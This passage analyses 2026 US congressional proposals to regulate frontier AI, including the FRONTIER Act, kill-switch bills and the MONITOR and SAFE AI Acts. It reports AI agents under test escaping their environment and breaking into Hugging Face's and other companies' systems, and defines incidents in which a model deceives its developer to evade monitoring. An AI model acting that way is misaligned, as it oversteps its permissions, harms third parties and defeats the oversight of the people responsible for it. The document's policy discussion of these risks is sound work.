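The main argument for the framework was federal capacity. If AI becomes a serious national security problem within a few years, Bullock argues, only the federal government will have the expertise and resources to regulate it, and building them takes time. Federal agencies can also write detailed regulations, which state frontier AI laws mostly lack. Illinois relies on generally accepted auditing standards, whereas CAISI could have set its own minimum requirements and revoked auditors' licenses for poor work. Bullock makes a similar point about California, where Elon Musk's xAI complied with the law by publishing a safety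 framework that described its practices only in general terms.

Bullock also cites the administration's use of export controls on June 12, eight days after the draft's release, to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from public use. Whether or not the decision was justified, officials improvised it with powers Congress designed for other purposes, and the company had no hearing.

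Bullock weighed these benefits against the drawbacks of preemption. The draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". No existing preemption law uses the words "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how courts would read them. Bullock expected judges to consider what a state law does in practice as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California restriction on meat sales because in practice it regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing. Under that approach, the draft could have displaced Texas rules against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps some state laws on children's use of chatbots.

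Bullock worried even more about laws that states had not yet written. As AI becomes more capable, states may be ready to pass measures in 2027, 2028 or 2029 that were politically impossible in 2026. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, so a federal law that was adequate in 2026 might stay in force long after it became too weak.

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that Bullock often writes of "AI development" where the draft refers to developing an AI *model*. The draft defines a model as a set of learned numerical values, while most state laws regulate the products that companies build with models. The draft also expressly preserves state laws on those products. For example, an operator can follow Idaho's chatbot law by changing account settings, disclosures or filters without retraining a model. *A Missing Word* accepts that the draft would have covered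 the frontier safety laws and probably a few others, such as California's requirement that developers document their training data.

The reply is convincing about many of Bullock's examples, including the Idaho law. But it does not address the loss that worried Bullock most, because a new state law on frontier model safety would regulate model development on either reading. The draft also preempted somewhat more than its federal duties covered. ArcaMax reported that Trahan's office itself listed the California training-data law among those the draft would override.

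Bullock said it would be reasonable for Congress to make a narrower trade, replacing state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting with federal rules on the same subjects. The sponsors largely adopted that approach in H.R. 9925.

### Who is covered and what they must publish

H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers. Those in a higher tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below.

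| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly compliance audit; register with the government |
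| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Hire a licensed organization to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

The lowest tier has no revenue test, whereas the June draft would have exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less. A laboratory with no revenue would therefore have to report on its models and incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit until its revenue passed $50 million, however much it spent.

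A developer must publish its report on a new model by the day it releases the model. The report covers the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it, and the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results. The safety framework is broader. It explains how the developer decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, chooses whether to release the model or use it internally, and protects the model weights from theft. The first frameworks would be due a year after enactment, and a developer that significantly changed its framework would have 30 days to publish its reasons.

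Companies could redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but would have to explain each redaction and give the government the full text. Large developers would also send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the risks from using their own models internally, normally once every three months. This matters because a company may use a model for its own research well before releasing it.

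### Two kinds of audit

In the yearly audit of a large developer, the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework. The auditor does not need a license but must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

For very large developers, H.R. 9925 adds an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. The organization judges whether the developer's safety measures are good enough and reports to the developer and the department at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommendations, and the organization then has a week to judge whether the planned response is adequate.

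Under the bill, safety measures are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard is hard to apply because verifiers would have to compare benefits such as faster medical research with a small chance of a mass-casualty attack. A developer that expected enormous benefits could also use them to justify a substantial risk.

Bullock had complained that the draft did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate. H.R. 9925 sets deadlines for the company's response but does not expressly require it to carry out the recommendations. It leaves the department to specify by regulation when corrective action is mandatory.

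Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The immunity could persuade more organizations to become verifiers, but it would remove much of the financial pressure to be careful. The department could still revoke the license of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be unsafe.

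The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this division of labor because specialists would do the technical work and the department would step in only if a catastrophe were imminent.

### Incidents and emergency orders

Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
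- the developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

The thresholds for catastrophic risk are the same as in Anthropic's draft (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). The harm must come from a single incident in which the model helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evaded human control.

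Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident to the Commerce Department, instead of the draft's 15 days. If the incident created an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The bill does not define loss of control, so it is unclear whether a model briefly escaping a test environment would count as one. The department could order an extra assessment of a very large developer after an incident, but could not issue subpoenas to investigate the incident.

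H.R. 9925 would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This power was not in the sponsors' summary of the June draft. The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could also ask for a hearing, at which the department would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after a new finding of danger.

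Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The bill would therefore let the government act before defending its decision in court, whereas Anthropic's October draft would have required the government to go to court first.

The executive branch, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. That would discourage improvised measures like the export controls on Fable 5, though an administration could still try to justify such measures on other grounds.

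Violating an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Most other violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. The US attorney general could sue to enforce the rules, as could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports. States would therefore have a part in enforcement, even though they would lose some power to write rules.

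### What changed between the draft and the bill

The sponsors dropped the draft's sections on workers, education, research and cybersecurity. They also dropped its whistleblower protection, which had forbidden AI companies to retaliate against workers who reported violations of federal AI law. Bullock thought even this was too narrow because, unlike Grassley's bill, it did not cover dangers that broke no law. H.R. 9925 would let anyone report an incident to the government confidentially, but it would give employees who did so no new protection from being fired. Trahan's office describes the bill as the parts of the draft that concern the Commerce Department. That may explain the omission, since a labor committee would probably have claimed jurisdiction over the whistleblower section.

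CAISI lost its role too. The draft would have established it in law, authorized $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. H.R. 9925 instead gives the work to a new under secretary for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the office's only legal basis is a line in the bill's list of definitions. The bill authorizes no money for the office, apart from fees to cover the cost of registering developers.

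Preemption became narrower, but it also became permanent instead of ending after three years. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. They could still pass laws to protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. The narrower scope removes most of the conflicts in Bullock's examples. But a state that wanted stricter rules in any of the three restricted areas would have to wait for Congress to change the law.

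The new clause has drafting problems. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the word "new" could let a court decide that laws already in force survive. The clause also protects every AI developer, including those too small for the federal rules to cover, so some companies might face no such rules under federal or state law.

Timing is another problem, because preemption would start immediately but most of the federal duties would start later. Safety frameworks and compliance audits would begin a year after enactment. The licensed verifiers would probably start later still, because their deadline depends on when the department issues the first license. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready.

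Bullock still wanted some changes but praised H.R. 9925 much more warmly than the draft. The narrower preemption clause had met the main objection.

### No committee vote that summer

On July 23, the House referred H.R. 9925 to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. As of September 9, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction and referral. Neither committee had marked up or reported the bill.

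The list of official actions rules out a committee vote on H.R. 9925 by September 9, so it was still an introduced bill, the middle of the three grades of shelf bill. Press coverage could give a different impression, because the subheading of *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) mentions a measure on transparency, incident reporting and outside audits for advanced AI developers, which sounds like H.R. 9925. The article reported on September 17 that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

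ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported in June that many observers expected even the draft to fail in committee, because some companies and members of Congress opposed it. The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft did not meet "the enormity of the moment". The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

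### How ready H.R. 9925 was

The table grades the bill as introduced. As with S. 2938, it leaves out fit.

| Test | Position on September 9, 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| **Text** | | |
| Complete language | Full bill, but with wrong cross-references and no definition of loss of control | Mostly met |
| Durable definitions | Department can raise the thresholds but not lower them | Partly met |
| Powers and penalties | Rulemaking, audits and large fines; no subpoena power to investigate incidents | Mostly met |
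| Cost estimate | None published | Not met |
| **Coalition** | | |
| Sponsor who controls a committee | Obernolte and Trahan sat on Energy and Commerce, but neither chaired it | Not met |
| Companion bill | Sponsors announced none at introduction | Not met |
| Both parties | Three Republicans and three Democrats | Met |
| Settled jurisdiction | Two House committees had a claim | Partly met |
| Main dispute bargained | Sponsors had agreed on narrower preemption, but its timing and scope were still in dispute | Partly met |
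| President willing to sign | No commitment; White House skeptical of strict requirements in June | Uncertain |
| Vehicle or floor time | Neither secured | Not met |
| **Implementation** | | |
| Agency with staff and money | New office with no general funding | Not met |
| Working methods | Verifiers would propose their own methods for the department to approve | Partly met |
| Early effective dates | Emergency power at once; regulations due in 180 days; most duties after a year | Partly met |
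| Emergency powers | Secretary could suspend or restrict a dangerous model | Met |

The bill was stronger than S. 2938 on bipartisan support and emergency powers. One minor problem was that the bill numbers its definitions but refers to them by letter in other sections, presumably because someone changed the format late in drafting.

The threshold rule is a more serious flaw. When the department reviews the 10^26 threshold, it must consider more efficient training methods. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill only allows the department to raise it. A committee could fix this by changing a few words.

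Setting up the office would be harder. Starting without staff or a budget, the new under secretary would have 180 days to issue three sets of regulations and create a system for receiving incident reports. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said in June that he was seeking more money for CAISI through the annual spending bills, but H.R. 9925 doesn't give CAISI any of this work. Implementation would also depend on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who would choose the under secretary and decide whether to issue an emergency order. Bullock noted before the bill's introduction that Lutnick had generally been skeptical of concerns about AI safety.

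## September 2026: pressure to act and no law

Congress passed all five of the earlier laws, but in September 2026 the House left for its election recess without passing any of the several AI bills available. The heads of leading AI companies had asked for regulation or a slower pace of development. In Kingdon's terms, officials had noticed a problem and specialists had proposed solutions, but political conditions did not allow a law.

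### How the pressure built

The pressure began in April when Anthropic announced Mythos, whose hacking abilities helped persuade Trahan to work with Obernolte. In mid-July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic then checked its own tests and found three cases since April in which its models had entered outside companies' systems without permission.

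In early August, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the federal government to help build tools for deliberately slowing AI development. An op-ed from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), describes the letter and the incidents.

On September 9, OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) used Kingdon's term "policy window" and asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, expected to support bills that raised safety standards even if OpenAI would have written them differently. The same week, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction.

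Anthropic's Dario Amodei said on September 12 that the industry had to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day, and Elon Musk added his support, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, said he had never had an industry or a chief executive ask for regulation.

Seven days after Lehane declared the window open, Everett and Gold (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026) called it "essentially shut" until after the midterm elections.

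### Who would hold the switch

On July 23, the same day that Obernolte and Trahan introduced H.R. 9925, Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve the records investigators would need.

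After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to use the switch. The order could range from slowing a system to shutting it off, depending on how serious the incident was, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). A company without a working switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order up to $20 million a day.

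The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. It also administers the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which still lacked a settled definition in June 2026. The bill might therefore have passed quickly but not taken full effect for years.

Another difficulty is that the administration of the day would control the power to shut down models, as Stan (2026) notes in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*. A president who did not believe the danger was real might never use that power, and one with a grudge against a company might use it too readily.

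Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, avoided that problem by leaving the decision to the companies. His AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down, but the government could not order a shutdown. This made the bill easier for opponents of regulation to accept but also weaker, because a company might hesitate to switch off a profitable product, especially if the evidence of danger was unclear.

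On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it by objecting. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul warned that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyzes prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

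Kennedy had some reason to think so. A bipartisan Senate group had studied AI and in 2024 recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop it and make it safer. Little came of the group's report, according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

### Testing, a duty of care and a ban

Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September asking for a vote on S. 2938, their bill for a federal testing program. They argued that the hacking incidents had removed any doubt about what AI agents could do, and that the industry's own tests were not enough. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that the bill would ensure it continued. By the end of the month, he was calling for mandatory tests before release, which S. 2938 does not clearly require.

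The proposal with the most powerful sponsors had no published text. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, on a successor to the Thune-Klobuchar bill that the committee had approved in 2024. Stan summarizes a Reuters report on the draft's terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

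The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI preferred these talks to the other efforts in Congress. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people close to the negotiations thought the draft was the only realistic chance of a law before the elections. The negotiators hoped to introduce it in the week of September 14. On September 29 Cruz told the Senate that the three were still working on it.

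Cruz said this while blocking a different bill, for which Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had requested unanimous consent. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill, which did not yet have a number. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and did nothing about the "patchwork" of state laws.

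In September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill that went much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Banning precursors could be far broader than banning superintelligence, depending on which traits the bill lists. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

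The bills therefore differed on who would have the power to stop a model. Kennedy would have left it to the companies, Lieu and Moran would have given it to the homeland security secretary, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have given it to the commerce secretary. Sanders and Casar wanted Congress to decide in advance.

### The president and the Speaker

President Trump rejected the warnings in social media posts on September 14. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and claimed the government already had tremendous power over the companies. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Emanuel had also been struck by the industry leaders' calls for regulation, but Trump treated them as a reason for suspicion.

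Trump's opposition mattered because Republicans controlled both chambers and Congress rarely overrides a veto. Even so, Thune said the same day that "Congress has a job to do" and that guardrails for frontier models made sense, although he wanted a "light touch" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 2026). But Kennedy saw "no appetite" for regulation among Senate Republicans (WFMD, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). The subject hardly came up at their policy lunch on September 15.

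Speaker Mike Johnson largely followed Trump's lead. He did not rule out legislation, but said that companies could police themselves and that a moratorium would end the United States' advantage over China. He said that companies should slow down if they wanted to. The executives' appeals thus gave him an argument against a law, since a company does not need permission to slow down. But Amodei and Altman risked falling behind their competitors if either company slowed down alone.

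Johnson's view was enough to keep a bill off the House floor, though it is hard to separate its influence from that of Trump's. In 2002 House Republican leaders also preferred a weaker bill, but they gave way when share prices were falling and President Bush wanted something to sign.

### Disagreement among the bills' supporters

No single bill had the support of everyone who wanted a law. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the talks on the Thune-Klobuchar draft. She wanted strong federal standards with independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Cruz insisted that any federal standard deal with those state laws, so a bill that satisfied one of the two senators could easily lose the other's support.

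Preemption helps explain why the Thune-Klobuchar talks were difficult and why some Democrats disliked the FRONTIER Act, but it does not explain Kennedy's defeat. Paul objected to regulating an entire industry without hearings and a debate, and would presumably have raised the same objection to a bill with a different preemption clause.

The leaders' position probably also contributed to the divisions. In October 2001 the administration wanted a bill and both parties' leaders were ready to bring one to the floor, so negotiators had a strong reason to agree on a single text. In September 2026 House leaders were not offering a vote, and Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, did not expect one in the Senate. Each sponsor had little to lose by continuing to promote their own bill.

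### The election calendar

The Senate returned from a five-week break on September 14, and the House was due to leave at the end of that week and return after Election Day. Barrasso cited the tight schedule. Even Obernolte, who needed floor time for H.R. 9925, doubted that keeping members in Washington for more of September would produce a law.

The calendar does not fully explain why Congress passed no law. House leaders planned a vote that same week on the Ratepayer Protection Act, meant to stop data centers from raising people's electricity bills, so they could find time for an AI problem that already worried voters. In 2002, approaching midterms had sped up the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The House returned after the 2026 elections, but by early December none of the major frontier AI bills had passed.

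The elections gave some members a reason to wait. LaCasse reports that House Democrats were planning a select committee on AI, with subpoena power, in case they won the majority.

### No harm that voters could see

"We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Warner told the Associated Press. The Hugging Face breach was arguably a focusing event by Birkland's definition, because it was sudden and revealed the possibility of greater harm. But the direct victim was a technology company, and few voters would have noticed any damage. By September the story was two months old, and Washington's alarm came from a series of warnings by people who build AI.

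Warnings put less pressure on Congress than earlier shocks did. In 2008, members could watch share prices fall within hours of voting down the bank rescue, but nobody could see comparable damage when the Senate blocked Kennedy's bill. People can also question the motives of whoever gives a warning, as Trump did.

Lack of urgency was a bigger obstacle than public opinion. Lieu and Moran cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters, including majorities in both parties, supported requiring a shutdown capability. The poll does not show that those voters would vote against a representative who ignored the idea. Even Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored Warner's bill, said the Senate should return to Washington if an AI catastrophe occurred before the election, and otherwise take up the issue afterward.

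The lack of visible harm may also explain why the president's opposition was so hard to overcome. Bush came to support the Senate's accounting bill within three weeks in July 2002, while investors were losing money and companies were collapsing. Trump faced no similar pressure to change his mind. The lack of visible harm and the president's opposition explain more of why no law passed than preemption or the calendar does.

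### Executive action in place of a law

The administration could also say it was already acting. In June, Trump ordered federal agencies to create a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Officials finished it by the August 1 deadline and shared an outline with some companies, but did not publish the framework. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for its release, and the group Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. Without the text, outsiders could not judge whether the reviews were a reasonable substitute for S. 2938 or Warner's board.

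On September 29, Trump and Johnson had lunch at the White House with technology executives including Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Trump and the executives then signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. It said that turning its steps into law might make sense "over time". When a reporter asked why the public should trust the executives to regulate themselves, Trump said it was because they're "outstanding people".

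The same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In early October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to keep America ahead in AI. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes the force as a four-member team, led by former SEC chairman Jay Clayton, that would coordinate the government's work on AI.

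Kingdon observed that a window can close because participants feel they have dealt with the issue. The joint commitment and the new team may have had that effect later in the autumn, but they cannot explain why nothing passed in mid-September, before either existed. The review framework did exist by then and made mandatory testing seem less urgent. In 2002 the SEC's proposed accounting rules gave opponents a similar reason to wait, but Congress passed a law anyway. Executive action therefore probably helps to stop a bill only when other conditions are already against it.

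### Whether better drafts would have changed the result

Some flaws in the drafts did matter. A precise definition of "advanced AI model" could have answered Paul's point about prescription software, though not his demand for hearings. But a better text may achieve little by itself. H.R. 9925's sponsors had already narrowed the preemption clause that drew the most criticism in June, yet in mid-September Roll Call was still describing the bill as overriding state laws on AI development for three years, as the June draft would have done. The improvement had changed some experts' opinions but apparently was not widely known.

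Kennedy's bill is stronger evidence that drafting was not the main obstacle. It came from a Republican, and it would have created no new agency and given the government no power to shut anything down. It was about as small a step as Congress could have taken on frontier AI, yet one senator blocked it. A single objection is enough to defeat a request for unanimous consent, however, so the bill may still have had 60 votes. Its support was never counted.

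Earlier work on the Thune-Klobuchar draft would have had the best chance of making a difference. Its sponsors included Thune, who controls the Senate floor schedule, and Cruz, who chairs the responsible committee, so its coalition was much readier than those behind the other proposals. But it had no public text when the pressure to act peaked. Cruz had canceled a committee markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. If the committee had approved an AI bill then, Thune would have had a bill ready for the floor in September, as Daschle did when WorldCom's accounting scandal broke.

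That might have been enough for a Senate debate, and perhaps a vote. To become law, a bill would still have needed Johnson to schedule it in the House and Trump to sign it.

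## The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections and will take over when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Speaker Johnson will then lose control of the House schedule, but President Trump will still be able to veto bills they pass.

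By early December, Congress had three new texts on frontier AI. Lori Trahan had rewritten the FRONTIER Act. On December 2, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) released a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff (D-California) announced the MONITOR Act the next day as part of a package of AI safety measures, according to another release from Targeted News Service. All three texts came out after the summer's hacking incidents, so they could be shelf bills only for a later shock.

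### A regulator in the Commerce Department and no preemption

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's position on state laws changed within six months. Both the June draft and H.R. 9925, the July bill, would have overridden some state laws. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that many Democrats still considered the July bill a nonstarter in early October because it would preempt state laws. Party leaders also resented Trahan for bypassing them to propose it.

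Some Republicans have their own reasons to protect state laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, Maloy said the SAFE AI Act would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

Trahan may still have lost Republican support by dropping preemption. Jay Obernolte, who led the July bill with her, is not a sponsor of the revision, although Trahan has said they are still talking. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, partly endorsed the July bill in October. The same month, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that an effective national framework was impossible unless Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, got serious about preempting state rules on frontier models.

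Democrats will need votes from some of those Republicans. In a letter published on November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote that the party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Even with 56, it would be four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate, and further from the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

Putting the regulator in the Commerce Department creates another difficulty. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has promised to investigate the chipmaker Nvidia and what he called "corrupt abuse of power" by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the department. Democrats would be giving new authority over AI companies to an official they are investigating. They might accept that because the office will outlast Lutnick, or ask for tighter limits on the secretary's discretion.

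### Verifiers, licenses and government evaluators

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organizations, private bodies that the department would have licensed under H.R. 9925. The Foundation for American Innovation praised this approach in the July bill because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, so practices can change as models do. But without a federal standard, two verifiers could reach different conclusions about similar precautions. Verifiers would also have few customers. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that only about five companies were in the July bill's top tier, the only tier required to hire a verifier. A verifier that lost one of them would lose a large part of its market.

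The MONITOR Act also uses independent verification organizations, but it adds a license, so a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. Schiff has revived licensing, an idea that was in the outlines of 2023 and 2024 but that later bills left out.

Licensing may seem less radical than it did in 2023. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes the current arrangement as ad hoc, with the White House deciding on releases through executive orders and export controls while testing remains voluntary. A statute could give companies a more predictable process, although they would probably prefer one that could not block their releases.

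The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had supported a similar idea. It called truly independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions and favored a law requiring every company to have them.

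The choice between private and government evaluators is partly about speed. Khan argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry that does not yet exist. Private organizations, however, can pay higher salaries and may recruit specialists more easily. Third Way considers both routes possible but thinks either depends on properly funding CAISI, whose $15 million budget is too small to assess models systematically.

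The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under that rule, Hugging Face could presumably have sought compensation from OpenAI after the July breach. Liability would give developers a reason to be careful even where the government has set no standard, but it would do little to prevent a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

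The draft's most unusual provision would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think these powers would be enough to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems would design their successors without people.

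Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check than limits on capabilities, but better algorithms could make them ineffective, as with the fixed threshold in S. 2938. To limit capabilities directly, CAISI would need an agreed way to measure them. A company would also have to predict a model's capabilities before training it, or stop training partway through if tests showed that the model was improving too fast.

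### A dangerous model under each proposal

Suppose one of the largest developers finishes training a model after the law has taken full effect. Tests show that the model can break into power companies' control systems without human help and that users can easily remove its safeguards. The developer wants to release it the following week.

The revised FRONTIER Act would set no federal standard for the model to fail, but a verifier could conclude that the developer's precautions were inadequate. Under the July bill, the developer would then have had 14 days to respond. If Trahan has kept that bill's emergency procedure, the commerce secretary could act sooner, but only if the secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. In an urgent case, the secretary could issue a provisional order at once. The developer might argue that a model still on its own servers posed no imminent risk.

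Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to persuade the regulator to allow the release. An independent organization would evaluate the model, and the regulator could then withhold approval without having to show that an attack was imminent. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues does not give the legal standard for approval or a deadline for the decision. A deadline would matter a great deal to companies because, without one, an understaffed regulator could hold back safe models for months.

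Approval for release would also come late, because a developer might already have used the model in its own research for months. The license alone would not prevent that.

The SAFE AI Act would involve the government earliest. CAISI might already have limited how fast the developer could increase its models' capabilities, possibly forcing it to slow down during training. Government evaluators would then test the model before the company's own staff could use it. If it did not meet the federal standards, the developer would have to correct it, and the commerce secretary could block its release as unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs described a stricter test for an emergency order, a "serious and immediate danger".

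The same test result would therefore lead to an argument about imminence under the FRONTIER Act, a refused license under the MONITOR Act and a failed federal standard under the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE AI Act's procedure seems the most likely to catch the model early, but only once its evaluators and standards are in place.

### The 18-month delay

Under the SAFE draft, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after enactment, but most other measures would take effect 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues call this the draft's biggest problem. If a similar law had passed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, most of its duties would not have applied until October 2027.

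If the same developer finished its model six months after the law passed, the secretary could order the company to stop. But the government might not have evaluators inside the company or standards for the model to meet. Unless the draft starts incident reporting early, the secretary might have to rely on the developer, a whistleblower or another agency to learn of the danger. The secretary would also have to decide what counts as a serious and immediate danger with little guidance from regulations.

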